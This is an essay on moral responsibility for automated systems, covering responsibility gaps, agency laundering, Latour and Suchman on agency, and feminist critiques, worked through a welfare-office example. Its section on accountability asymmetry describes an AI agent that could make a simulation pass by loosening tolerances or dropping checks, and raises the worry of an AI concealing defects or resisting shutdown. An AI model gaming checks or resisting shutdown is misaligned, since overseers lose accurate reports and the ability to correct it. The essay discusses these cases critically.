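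Deborah Johnson rejects the idea that technology alone could create a responsibility gap. She argues that whether anyone is responsible for a machine depends on how people divide up duties as they design, buy and use it, and that they could divide them differently. With Merel Noorman, she argues that "autonomy" is a metaphor that discourages people from examining how the machine works and seeing that engineers and officers decide which tasks to hand over and within what limits. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue similarly in *The accountability vacuum* that attributing an AI agent's failure to "autonomous behaviour" seems to explain it but leaves out who trained the system, set its permissions and approved its use.

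This reply gives the welfare office something to do. Its contract could oblige the vendor to test for back pay and name an official who must answer for wrongful stops. But assigning a duty does not supply the means to perform it, as the clerk's existing duty to check the list shows. Negotiation also favours whoever has the better lawyers, and the claimant has no seat at the table. Johnson can answer that people should negotiate better arrangements, which seems right, though it concedes that a bad arrangement may leave nobody fit to blame until somebody changes it. (Matthias's own view of the remedy is now partly political. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.)

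People can also take responsibility without being at fault. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze compares technologists with parents. We expect parents to apologise, explain and clean up when their child does damage, even if they could not have controlled or foreseen it. Goetze calls this relationship *moral entanglement*, in which part of a person's identity is so closely tied to someone or something else that it is unclear where her own agency ends. Programmers and the staff who run a system are entangled with it through their professional roles. They should therefore explain its decisions, apologise for its mistakes, and replace it if nobody can explain it.

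Goetze's theory is useful because the claimant needs an explanation and her money back, whoever was at fault. It does not give her anyone to blame, and Goetze does not claim that it does. A harder problem is deciding how much each entangled person owes. The clerk works with the system every day, and an office could make her apologize for software she did not choose and cannot replace. Goetze admits that the theory needs more detail.

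The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argued in 2025 that when an AI system does harm, many people are responsible, and the practical difficulty is dealing with so many. In the welfare office, they could include the director, the vendor's managers, the programmers who overlooked back pay and the officials who signed the contract. Kiener's account fits this case better than the idea of a responsibility gap does, at least if some of these people were careless. But having many responsible people may be of little use to the claimant if each one blames the others, which is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. How many people are responsible also depends on what counts as responsibility. If owing an explanation is enough, many people may be responsible even though nobody deserves blame.

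### Four gaps and two conditions for control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci avoid some of this confusion by dividing the responsibility gap into four:

- In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame for a harm. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people who act through a machine cannot explain their own conduct to one another.
- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens cannot get an explanation of a decision from a public body.
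- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who design, control or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

The welfare office could have the last three problems without the first. The director may be fully to blame for buying a system she never tested, but punishing her would not enable the clerk to explain why a payment stopped, get the claimant an explanation from anyone else, or make the programmers consider what happens to people who lose a month's rent.

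To close these gaps, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on Santoni de Sio's work with Jeroen van den Hoven on *meaningful human control*, the demand that people keep enough understanding and influence over a system to answer for what it does. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can have this kind of control without operating the system directly. The account sets two conditions, which apply to the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations.

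*Tracking* requires the arrangement to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Suppose a farmer wants an alarm that tells wolves from huskies, and its makers train it on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies in towns. It may learn to detect snow instead, and fail to sound when a wolf walks into town. *Tracing* requires that at least one person know enough about the system, and have enough moral awareness, to be a fitting target of blame or praise for what it does. That person may have made the decisive choice much earlier, as the drunk driver did.

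The wrongful stop fails the tracking condition. The reason to stop payments is that someone no longer qualifies, but the system responded to a lump sum that had no bearing on eligibility. The stop may also fail the tracing condition, since nobody both saw the file and understood the system, and an override button would fix neither problem.

Tracking leaves open whose reasons count. The director wants to trim the rolls and the law says to pay everyone who is entitled. A system could follow the director's reasons perfectly and wrong a great many claimants. (Feminist critics have a different objection, that the ideal pictures a self-contained person who stands outside the machine and steers it.)

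### Gaps that people might welcome

Most of these writers assume that responsibility gaps are bad, but John Danaher, in later work, argues that some are welcome. A hospital with one ventilator and two patients who need it, for example, faces a tragic choice. Danaher says people cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was a right answer, by choosing and living with the guilt, or by passing the choice to someone else, who then carries the burden. A machine feels no guilt, so giving it the choice could spare everyone that burden, provided that people accept the gap and do not look for someone to blame afterwards.

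One can reply that delegation only moves the choice to whoever decides how the machine will rank patients. That person makes the tragic choice in advance, for hundreds of patients at once. Danaher might answer that choosing a rule hurts less than choosing between two people in the next room, and this is probably true. But the hurt can be useful, because a doctor who feels that she has wronged a patient has a reason to explain herself to the family and to press for a second ventilator.

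However that dispute is resolved, the argument applies only to choices that really are tragic. The welfare claimant was entitled to her money, and paying her would have wronged nobody. An official who described stopping her payments as a hard choice best left to a machine would be making an excuse.

### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, examine excuses of this sort. Their opening example involves no computers. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it. To avoid his colleagues' anger, he appoints a committee whose members he knows will vote to abolish it, and when people complain he tells them that the committee decided. On their definition, an agent *launders* her agency when:

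1. she is morally responsible for some matter;
2. she ensures that something else, such as a process, a person or a machine, plays a causal part in it;
3. she credits that thing, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
4. she thereby obscures how far she caused the result herself;
5. as a result, she fails to account adequately for events for which she is responsible.

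The last condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Another department head might also expect the committee to abolish the subject, but appoint it because he believes departments should govern themselves. He has to account for appointing the committee, and can do so honestly.

Rubel and colleagues apply the definition to the Houston school district, which dismissed teachers based on scores from a program called EVAAS. The scores were so interconnected that recalculating one meant recalculating them all, at great expense. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of students' progress. But a student's progress differs from a teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on students' test scores. The district was responsible for dismissals, gave the program a part in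 them, and vouched for its reliability. By talking about students' progress, it drew attention away from its own decision to dismiss people based on a poor measure. Teachers were told they were ineffective, which the scores could not establish.

The word "laundering" suggests a deliberate trick, and a district official could fairly object that everyone knew the district used the program. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether a person can launder agency without intending to. Their complaint holds either way, because the teachers asked why they were losing their jobs and the answer they got did not address that question.

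Nobody is to blame in a true gap, whereas laundering, by its first condition, involves a responsible agent who has become hard to find. The claimant may be unable to tell which has happened, because in both cases the office tells her that the system decided. She would have to find out who chose the threshold, who knew about the back-pay problem and who gave the clerk so little time. Rubel and colleagues make the same point with Matthias's example of a robot pet that learns to gallop and injures a child. If the manufacturer sold the pet without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler, and then pleads that learning machines are unpredictable, that plea is itself an attempt at laundering. Rubel and colleagues take no position on whether true gaps exist.

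Rubel and colleagues also describe a court that avoided laundering. A Wisconsin judge had consulted a computer-generated risk score before sentencing a man named Loomis. The state's supreme court allowed this, but held that a score may not determine a sentence and that judges must have independent reasons for the sentences they impose. Rubel and colleagues take this to mean that responsibility stays with the judge, although they concede that a judge might think of his reasons after seeing the score.

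A person can shield a decision-maker from blame just as well as software can. If the welfare office tells the press that a human reviewed every decision to stop benefits, the clerk's review obscures the director's responsibility. Philosophical argument can show that the director ought to answer for the decision, but not whom the claimant, the newspapers or a court will blame. They may blame the clerk, whom the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish would call a *moral crumple zone*.

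### Holding a person and a machine to account

Now suppose the office gives the clerk's job to an AI agent. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that this removes a personal reason to be careful, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes. A clerk knows she could lose a promotion or her job for being careless, and this affects what she does before anything goes wrong. An AI system has no career to protect. Its operators can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, but these are repairs to a product. DeBardeleben calls this difference *accountability asymmetry*.

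DeBardeleben's main example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, but either might conceal a real error in the physics. A scientist who knowingly did that would risk her reputation. Better training, which he supports, may make the agent less likely to take the shortcut, but it does not give the agent a personal stake in the outcome. This asymmetry between scientist and agent remains even when there is no responsibility gap and everybody agrees which people are to blame.

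The obvious objection is that nobody expects an autopilot to be accountable either, and we hold only the manufacturer and the airline liable. DeBardeleben accepts much of this, but argues that liability affects what a system does only through the precautions a company takes beforehand, and otherwise applies after the damage is done. He wants companies to limit what an agent can change, make its consequential actions reversible, and ensure that the process that proposes an action is not the only one that approves and audits it. He is wary of giving AI systems a stake of their own, because a system with a strong interest in its own survival might conceal defects or resist being shut down.

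The argument is conceptual and does not measure how much fear of consequences improves people's work. DeBardeleben concedes that this pressure is often weak and not always fair. It can also push people in the wrong direction, as when a clerk rated on speed protects her career by leaving the stops in place.

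## How science and technology studies understand agency

Researchers in science and technology studies (STS) ask how people came to divide work between humans and machines, and they often study devices much simpler than a weapon or a neural network. Philosophers who argue about responsibility gaps usually start with that division already in place and ask whether the person or the machine controlled the outcome.

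### The door-closer

The best-known example is a door in Paris, which the French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour describes in *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992). A hinged door lets a visitor enter with a gentle push instead of breaking through the wall and bricking it up again to keep out the cold. Latour calls this exchange of a large effort for a small one *delegation*. To find out what a device contributes, he suggests imagining what people would have to do without it.

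But visitors forget to shut doors. The building's managers could try to train every visitor, or hire a porter, who would be bored and badly paid and might eventually leave his post. They could also fit a spring, which shuts the door every time but slams it, so people have to go through quickly and keep their distance from whoever is in front. Regulars learn to do this, but the door can hit people who don't know it. People have delegated closing the door to a device and now have to adapt to it. Latour calls the behaviour the device imposes *prescription*, a term he takes from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich.

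A hydraulic piston closes the door slowly so that it doesn't hit people in the face. But whoever pushes the door open has to supply the piston's energy, so Latour's grandmother and small nephews could not get in without help. The door also hinders furniture removers and people carrying packages, who Latour thinks are usually working-class or lower-middle-class. It can obstruct all these people without anyone having intended it.

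Latour uses "delegation" more broadly than a manager or a lawyer would. His sense covers a hinge, which saves people effort but makes no decision that a person had the authority to make. The software in the hypothetical welfare office saves the clerk some reading, which is delegation in Latour's sense. It also determines whose payments stop unless she objects, which is delegation in the narrower sense too.

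### Scripts, and people who do not follow them

In a passage quoted in *Notes on "The De-scription of Technical Objects"*, Akrich argues that such exclusions arise because designers imagine users with particular skills, tastes and motives, and build this picture into the object. She calls the result a *script*. The hydraulic door's script is written for an able-bodied adult with a free hand, and the welfare software's for a claimant who receives her wages every month and a clerk who reads each file. Latour's grandmother and the claimant with three months' back pay are both excluded because the designers did not have them in mind.

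Users may not follow the scripts that designers write for them. Latour's car sounded an alarm until he fastened his seat belt, so he had a mechanic disconnect the sensor. Engineers then invented a belt that straps the driver in when the door shuts. The sociologist Schulz-Schaeffer contrasts scripts with *affordances*, a concept that Donald Norman brought into design studies to describe general, lasting relations between objects and users. For example, a handle is easy for a hand to pull. The outcome of a script depends on whether both the people and the device do what the designer expected. A welfare clerk who approves every stop without reading it has departed from her script, and the vendor's design documents would not show this.

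Latour and Akrich helped to develop *actor-network theory*. Under its rule of *generalized symmetry*, researchers should describe what people and things contribute in the same terms, without assuming beforehand that only people act. The editors of a reprint of Latour's chapter explain that the rule means machines' behaviour often has a role comparable to people's, without implying that machines think or decide as people do. For example, a police officer and a speed bump can both slow a car. Latour (1999) blamed most misunderstandings of the theory on the pairing of "actor" with "network", which reminded sociologists of their old argument about individuals and social structure.

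The rule helps an investigator avoid two mistakes. Latour calls the first *technologism*, the idea that one can work out what people will do by looking at their machines, and the second *sociologism*, the idea that one can work out what machines will do by looking at the people. Someone who blames the wrongful stop on "the computer" makes the first mistake, and someone who blames it entirely on a careless clerk comes close to the second. An investigator who follows the rule has to trace the case from the payroll report through the threshold and the noon deadline to the missing rent.

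### Suchman on plans and configurations

In the 1980s, many artificial intelligence researchers treated intelligent action as the execution of a plan. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked for many years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that they had misunderstood what plans are for. Her example is a canoeist about to go down some rapids. He may study the river from the bank and decide to keep left, pass between two rocks, and then cut across to the right. Once on the water, he responds to the current with whatever skill he has. The plan helps him reach a position from which he can use that skill. Suchman therefore calls plans *resources* for action, which do not determine what a person does.

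In *Agencies in Technology Design*, Suchman gives an example from the anthropologist Charles Goodwin, who watched archaeologists classify the colour of soil. They wet a trowelful of dirt and hold it behind holes in a standard colour chart. Real dirt never quite matches the chart, so they need judgement to use it. Office rules are similar. If the rule is that payments stop when someone no longer qualifies, a clerk knows what to look for, but somebody still has to decide whether a lump sum of back pay counts as a rise in income. If nobody decides this before the software goes into use, the software will still treat back pay one way or the other.

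In Suchman's view, the capacity to act arises within a *configuration*, a particular arrangement of people and things, rather than simply being something people carry with them. One of her examples is Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia. As a patient loses consciousness, the work of keeping her alive passes from her own body to an arrangement of staff, machines and routines, and later it passes back. She is extremely dependent during this time, but her body still gives signs that the anaesthetist has to read. Goodwin found that rules about correct procedure can make the operation less safe, because they may lead people to disregard signs that do not count as proper evidence.

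Another example is a civil engineer who designs roads on a computer. She has walked over the site and discussed the project with colleagues, so the lines on her screen represent particular slopes and buildings to her. Suchman argues that the engineer and the software together have a wider capacity for thought and action, and that this capacity depends on what the engineer has learned away from the computer. The welfare clerk has an override button but has never met the claimant and has only 72 seconds to read the file. The button would be far more useful to a caseworker who knew the claimant and had an hour to spare. The clerk's control therefore depends on staffing and training as well as on what the screen allows.

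Drawing on the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, Suchman wants researchers to examine how people and machines differ in each arrangement and who gains from the way people draw the boundary between them. She does not conclude that the two are alike, and she thinks it is too vague to say that they shape each other. In a 1986 paper, republished as *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021), she describes designers as trying to make machines behave in "accountably rational" ways, meaning intelligible to people and responsive to what they do. When Suchman scanned the old typescript, the text-recognition software made errors that no human reader would make, and she saw these as illustrating her argument.

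"Accountable" in this sense means much less than having to answer to a court or an ombudsman. The welfare system might display a clear reason for a stop, and a chatbot could add an apology. But if the claimant complains, only the clerk can admit a mistake and promise to correct it, and only she could lose her job for breaking that promise.

### Does a machine take agency, imitate it or redistribute it?

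Some writers believe that machines take agency away from people. The French thinker Jacques Ellul argued in 1954 that technology had come to follow its own logic and that people were adapting to it. Matthias's learning lift is a narrower case, since nobody controls what it will do next. The welfare clerk has lost discretion if she used to decide who kept a benefit and can now only object to the system's list. But that discretion may pass to managers and programmers rather than to the machine, as Bovens and Zouridis found in computerised agencies.

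Others think that machines only imitate agency and that people who take the imitation seriously overlook the human choices behind it. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio use the term *sociotechnical blindness* for the belief that AI systems "got to be the way they are without human intervention". They have also written about the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which software detected that a car was being tested and reduced its emissions. The software helped to cause the deception, but people intended it. Kropp and Renner reply that Johnson and Verdicchio overlook how often people, too, act automatically.

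The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch offer a different reason for doubting that machines act. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), they distinguish actions that people are content to perform the same way every time, such as a salute, from actions that must change with the situation, such as writing a love letter. A machine can copy the movements of a salute, but they argue that only someone who has grown up in a society can know what belongs in a love letter. A clerk who sees that back pay falls outside the purpose of the income rule is using this kind of social knowledge.

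Chatbots have made the argument harder to defend, because they can now write letters that suit the recipient. Collins and Kusch's supporters can still say that a chatbot does not belong to the society whose standards it imitates. That may be true, but employers can no longer use it to predict which tasks a machine will fail at.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, share Johnson and Verdicchio's worry about hidden human choices but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if we rule out machine agency in advance, we will not notice when we are giving up our own. On their account, a system has more agency the more it has of four characteristics:

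- *underspecification*: it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- *directness of impact*: its actions affect the world without a person stepping in;
- *goal-directedness*: it behaves as if it had a measurable objective;
- *long-term planning*: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time.

A system that finds and summarises papers for a literature review by itself has more agency than a search engine, which leaves its user to choose and read them. Chan and colleagues say a factory robot has no agency in their sense, even if it runs for months without an operator, because it stays within the factory and affects only what it is making.

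Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that people can notice a loss of control without calling it agency. The dispute is partly about the word "agency", since Chan and colleagues insist that their use of it does not transfer any moral responsibility to the machine. But it is also about whether designers control the behaviour of computational artefacts. Johnson and Verdicchio wrote in 2017 that they do, which is doubtful if a system learns from experience or receives only a goal. Chan and colleagues' list also has a practical use. The welfare system does no long-term planning, but its impact is direct because the stops take effect at noon. The director could change this by requiring a clerk to approve each stop, though a clerk with 72 seconds per file might approve them all.

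Latour, Suchman and the German sociologist Werner Rammert hold that agency is redistributed among people and machines. Latour focuses on the whole chain of people and devices, along which engineers can move a duty, for example from a road sign to a speed bump. The title of Suchman and Thimm's interview (2024) sums up Suchman's current view that every machine acts within relations with people. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, whose categories Kropp and Renner apply to medical devices, allow that some devices have more agency than others. Kropp and Renner contrast a blood-pressure monitor, which a person can switch off, with a pacemaker, which intervenes by itself, and a wristband that adjusts its own warnings as its readings change.

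The wristband comes from Kropp and Renner's main example, a composite case drawn from two research projects on psychotherapy for children. A boy they call Noah began washing his hands carefully during the COVID-19 pandemic and eventually could not stop. The wristband measures his heart rate and skin conductance, and gives him a gentle signal when he is under stress so that he can use the techniques he has learned in therapy. It could increase his agency by helping him regain control until he no longer needs it, as his therapists hope. But if he uses the signals to avoid every stressful situation, it will reduce his agency by making him less free.

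Redistribution is the most useful of these accounts because it leads researchers to ask who gained and who lost. It can also include much of what the others get right. In the welfare office, the clerk has lost discretion and the director has gained power, and saying that "the system decided" hides the director's part. But the word "redistributed" can sound too mild to a claimant who had little influence before and now has none.

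### If agency is spread out, who answers?

An organisation could use this theory as an excuse. The director might say that because the clerk, the software, the vendor and the payroll report all acted together, no one in particular was responsible. Kropp and Renner seem to support her when they argue that responsibility cannot be assigned to separate actors, whether human or digital, because it arises from the relations between them. They recognise the risk that therapists, technicians and families will each assume that someone else is responsible.

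Their own article gives reasons to hold people responsible. They point out that certain people authorise the use of AI and that the AI is never one of them. They also say that people can deliberately change a technology, which cannot change itself, and that therapists must remain accountable for their patients' well-being. They are best read as saying that investigators should not expect to find responsibility by isolating the one component that produced the harm. On that reading, several people may still have to answer for setting up the arrangement and keeping it going. It is less plausible to read them as saying that responsibility cannot be attributed to individual actors at all, because that is hard to reconcile with what they say about therapists.

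Kropp and Renner offer seven guidelines for organising responsibility, though they do not claim to have a definitive answer. The guidelines include keeping systems open to revision and ensuring that users can manage without them, as pilots practise landing without an autopilot. Following them could prevent harm, but Noah's parents could not use them to work out who should be held responsible if the wristband misread his stress.

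Collins and Yearley (1992), in *Epistemological chicken*, attacked the principle of symmetry. They criticized Latour's account of the door-closer and a study by Michel Callon that treated scallops as actors alongside fishermen and marine biologists. A sociologist can study how biologists argue about scallops, but she has to rely on the biologists to tell her what the scallops did. Collins and Yearley therefore thought that sociologists who applied symmetry gave authority back to the experts they were supposed to examine. The welfare office case raises a similar problem, because an investigator may depend on the vendor to explain what its software contributed, and the vendor would probably prefer to blame the clerk.

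Callon and Latour (1992), in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, rejected the charge that they were bringing back technical determinism and said that their critics had created their own dilemma. Whichever side was right, the investigator can rely less on the vendor by testing the software herself.

In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that physical designs can settle political questions. His most famous example was a set of bridges on Long Island too low for the buses that poorer people used, though later scholars have disputed the story. Latour borrows from Winner's essay when he writes that heavy doors discriminate against the very young and the very old. In 1993 Winner accused sociologists of technology of studying how influential groups shape a device while neglecting how it affects everyone else, and of avoiding judgements about whether the results are good.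 For example, a researcher who followed the negotiations between the director and the vendor might never meet the claimant.

This criticism is fair of some STS research but less so of Suchman's, since she wants researchers to assess how an arrangement distributes benefits and harms. She writes that people meet their responsibility for technology "neither through control nor abdication", but through continuing engagement with it. On this view, a vendor would still be responsible for its product even if it lacked full control over how offices used it, and its duties would continue after delivery. Suchman does not say how much the vendor would have to do to meet that responsibility.

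De Vaujany, Leclercq-Vandelannoitte and colleagues favour relational accounts, but write in *Rethinking Responsibility in the Digital Age* that such accounts have not solved the concrete problem of *imputation*, or attributing an action to its author. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, they argue that people impute actions by connecting events into a story, and that digital systems increasingly supply the events. A murder weapon may carry fingerprints, but much software records who did what, where and when. The welfare office's log would show that the clerk opened the list at eight and left the stop in place. It would probably not show the meeting at which the director decided that one clerk was enough, so anyone who relied on the log alone would blame the clerk.

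A fuller description would correct this. It could show that the clerk had little chance to catch the error, that the designers had not thought about back pay, and that the director could have changed the threshold or the staffing. These facts help determine whether each person had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame. However, such descriptions come from particular places, and some of the best-known examples are illustrations rather than systematic studies, so they do not show how many clerks are in the same position.

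A description also doesn't settle who ought to answer for the harm. Two people could agree about every link between the payroll report and the unpaid rent and still disagree about whether the director should resign, because they disagree about how much testing she owed the claimants. Moving from a chain of causes to a duty requires a standard of care or a rule about who answers for whom. Chan and colleagues mention one such rule, under which a court may hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee harms someone. The court has to decide how carefully the employer should have checked the applicant, and it can't settle that from an account of how the employee and the employer acted together.

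## Feminist critiques of the autonomous machine

Some feminist writers have proposed a rule about who answers for whom, which is needed to judge the wrongful stop in the hypothetical welfare office. Most feminist work on autonomous machines, however, begins with the question of where engineers got their idea of autonomous action. A common answer is that they took it from an ideal of a person who needs no help, sees the situation from outside and leaves the dull work to others. Feminist philosophers had already argued that people are not like this.

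### Nobody decides alone

In *Relational Autonomy* (2000), the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together feminist essays on self-governance. Their opponent is the ideal of a self-made man who owes his choices to nobody. The argument against him runs roughly as follows:

1. To govern herself, a person needs abilities such as weighing reasons and trusting her own judgement.
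2. She acquires these abilities with other people's help, and she can lose them if people keep treating her as incompetent.
3. Her autonomy therefore depends on her relationships, so depending on others cannot by itself make her less autonomous.

Mackenzie and Stoljar keep the idea of autonomy because they need it to explain what oppression damages. Relational theorists disagree about how deeply autonomy depends on relationships. Some think relationships help to cause autonomy, much as good teaching causes literacy, while others think certain kinds of relationship, such as equal ones, are part of what autonomy is. The philosopher John Christman objected in 2004 that the second view denies autonomy to a woman who has thought hard about a subordinate role and chosen it, and may encourage others to overrule her. The first view avoids this problem, but defenders of the traditional ideal can accept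 it too, since they do not deny that people need others to raise them.

The second step is a factual claim that psychologists can test. The conclusion is partly conceptual because it depends on how one defines autonomy.

Engineers who describe a system as acting without human intervention leave out the human support it relies on. *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy* (Xu and Hauser, 2024) reports on a year in an engineering laboratory where roboticists patiently looked after an often helpless robot so that it could do things like pick up a bottle. But dependence does not distinguish machines from people if people are dependent too. An essay from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argues that human and machine autonomy both rest on external factors. To deny that the robot governs itself, a relational theorist therefore has to argue that it has no reasons of its own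 to weigh.

The argument is more useful in the claimant's case. To use her right to appeal, she may need an afternoon off work and somebody to explain what the system did with her back pay. Without these, the right does little for her, though her office may think it protects her well enough because it assumes that a capable adult can look after herself.

### The view from nowhere

In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), the historian of science Donna Haraway argues that everyone observes from a particular position, with particular eyes or instruments. Scientists who leave their position out of the account seem to see everything from nowhere, which Haraway calls the "god trick". In her view, this lets them claim authority without having to answer for it, because nobody can ask what they might have missed from where they stood.

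Haraway wants objectivity to come from partial views that people can locate, compare and criticise. She rejects relativism because she thinks someone who claims to see equally well from everywhere has no position to defend, just like someone who claims to see from nowhere. She also warns against assuming that people with little power automatically see clearly.

In *Feministische Science & Technology Studies (STS) und die Wissenschaften vom Künstlichen*, Suchman (2019) retells an example from artificial intelligence found by the historian of science Alison Adam. In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published a book presenting a general theory of how people solve problems, and in the 1980s Newell based a program called Soar on it. The theory drew on experiments in which people worked on formal logic, chess and coded puzzles. The book hardly described the participants, but Adam concluded from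 a close reading that they were apparently all men and mostly students at Carnegie Mellon University.

One can object that a theory's origin does not settle whether it is true, and that a few students may well solve problems as everyone else does. Adam answers that anyone who claims the theory holds for everyone should show that the students' particulars do not matter. This seems right, and it makes the dispute factual, so researchers can settle it by testing other people on other problems. Haraway's claim about what objectivity requires is conceptual and would stand even if the theory passed those tests.

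The same demand applies to a vendor who tells the welfare office that its system is 99 percent accurate, because somebody chose the test files and decided what counted as a correct result.

### Machines as servants

The cover of Suchman's 2007 book shows a hand-washing device designed by the thirteenth-century Arab scholar al-Jazari. The device combines a bird, a small human figure and visible machinery, and Suchman likes it because it is hard to tell who is doing what for whom. In contrast, people who sell household robots and software assistants usually make it clear that the customer gives orders and the machine obeys.

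Alexandra Chasin examined the relationship between women, servants and machines in a 1995 essay that Suchman discusses. When people describe a machine as a servant, they distinguish themselves, as people with better things to do, from whatever serves them, and so group human servants with machines. Chasin concludes that such machines help make it seem proper, even necessary, that some class of beings exists to serve. They also draw attention away from the people whose work keeps them running, among whom she lists bank staff, programmers and the workers in poor countries who make the chips.

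Chasin points out that as American households acquired more electronic appliances in the 1980s and early 1990s, the number of domestic workers also rose. This counts against the promise that appliances would replace servants. It is weaker evidence that appliances keep the idea of a servant class alive, because income inequality was also growing, which could explain why some people had money for both appliances and cleaners while others needed cleaning jobs.

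In *Surrogate Humanity* (2019), Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora add the history of race and empire. They argue that some people in liberal societies could think of themselves as free because enslaved people, colonised labourers and servants did the degrading work. Engineers now promise to give that work to robots, so that everyone can be free in the same way. Atanasoski and Vora object that this keeps the old idea that being free means having someone or something else do the dirty work, and that the promise hides people who still do it.

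One reply to these critiques is that a machine that scrubs floors wrongs nobody, as far as anyone knows, and the woman who used to scrub them may be glad of it. This reply is good where machines really take over the work but poor where people still do it out of sight, and only fieldwork can show which is more common. The claim that servant language changes how people treat human workers also needs evidence. An experiment could test, for example, whether people who order a voice assistant about become ruder to waiters. Chasin, Atanasoski and Vora interpret texts, products and history, which can show that the language is widespread but not how it affects behaviour.

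In the welfare office, the clerk spends every morning clearing the software's list, so it is hard to say whether the software assists her, as it is supposed to, or she assists it.

### Who draws the line

Karen Barad borrows an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a woman feels her way through a dark room with a stick. If she grips the stick firmly, it works as part of her body and she feels the floor, but if she holds it loosely, she feels the stick. The boundary between observer and observed depends on how she holds the stick rather than on the stick itself. Barad thinks scientific instruments work similarly, because different instruments separate observer and object at different places. An *agential cut* is a boundary that a particular practice draws in this way within something not already divided.

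Applied to people and machines, the argument has four steps:

1. People and machines often act together, and nothing fixes in advance where one's contribution ends and the other's begins.
2. Particular practices, such as contracts, screen designs and official forms, draw the line.
3. Where the line falls makes a difference to people's lives.
4. Those who help to draw it must therefore answer for its effects.

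Barad thinks such lines are necessary because meaning depends on them, which is why, in a phrase Suchman quotes, "accountability is mandatory".

Suppose the welfare office's form for recording mistakes has separate boxes for human error and system error, and its rules count any benefit stop that a clerk has opened as human error. The claimant's lost rent is then recorded as the clerk's mistake. On Barad's view, the director, who approved the form, should have to defend it.

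Vocabulary can also change where people draw the line between humans and machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed giving a robot soldier a number that rises each time somebody reports an ethical violation. Once the number passes a threshold, the robot stops firing. Arkin called the number guilt. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) compares it to a thermostat and points out that "weapons disabler" would describe it just as well without suggesting remorse. Hearing that a robot feels guilt may make a politician more willing to let it shoot. The phrase "wishful mnemonics" comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained that researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped the programs would do.

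The fourth step is the weakest. The clerk helps to draw the line whenever she fills in the form, but it would be odd to blame her for the form's design. Suchman explains that accountability here depends less on finding an author than on assessing an arrangement's effects. That view is easier to accept, but it holds the director to a much lower standard than a court would. Some differences between people and machines also don't depend on anyone's form, such as the fact that only the claimant can go hungry.

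The first step is conceptual, while the second and third are factual and often easy to check. The office could change the form and see whether clerks still get the blame.

### Suchman and Weber on autonomous weapons

Suchman and Weber's *Human–machine autonomies* (2016) applies several of these ideas to weapons. Jutta Weber is a German philosopher and researcher in science and technology studies. She and Suchman point out that killing in war can be legal only if attackers can tell combatants from civilians, and that this has become harder just as armed forces are spending more on weapons that would find targets and fire without human deliberation. Opponents of such weapons say that machines must not make decisions that belong to people. Suchman and Weber agree, but want to give these opponents a better account of how people and machines differ.

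Feminist critiques of the autonomous machine start with the history of the word "autonomy". For Enlightenment philosophers, an autonomous person was a rational individual who gave laws to himself. In the 1940s the American mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on a device to predict the path of an enemy bomber so that gunners could hit it. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) describes how Wiener tried to reproduce a hidden pilot's intentions with vacuum tubes, resistors and condensers. This work became a model for *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A gun that corrects its aim and a person who corrects her reach both use feedback, so cyberneticists thought they could explain purposeful behaviour without assuming a mind behind it.

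From the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others developed *behaviour-based robotics*. Earlier robots built a detailed internal model of a room before crossing it, whereas these robots had no central plan. Their sensors directly triggered simple behaviours, such as turning away from an obstacle, and more complicated behaviour emerged when several of these ran together.

Suchman and Weber think that both movements challenged the Enlightenment picture, since they explained action as an exchange between a body and its surroundings rather than as reasoning inside one head. But the engineers then presented their machines as individuals that act by themselves, which restored part of that picture and left out the people who chose the sensors, the goals and the test room.

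The chapter then discusses the US Defense Department's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* for 2013 to 2038, which describes a development from automatic systems that need human control to autonomous ones that make decisions without it. *Wishful Mnemonics* quotes the edition for 2011 to 2036, which calls autonomous systems "self-directed toward a goal", yet "governed by laws and strategies that direct their behavior". An autonomous person is supposed to set her own laws, but somebody in the department or at a contractor writes the laws for these machines. In the same edition, the department promises that people will decide on lethal force for the foreseeable future, while stressing throughout how useful more autonomy would be.

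Suchman and Weber argue that automation is something people are doing and can therefore intervene in. Describing its future as a "roadmap" suggests instead that its course is already set.

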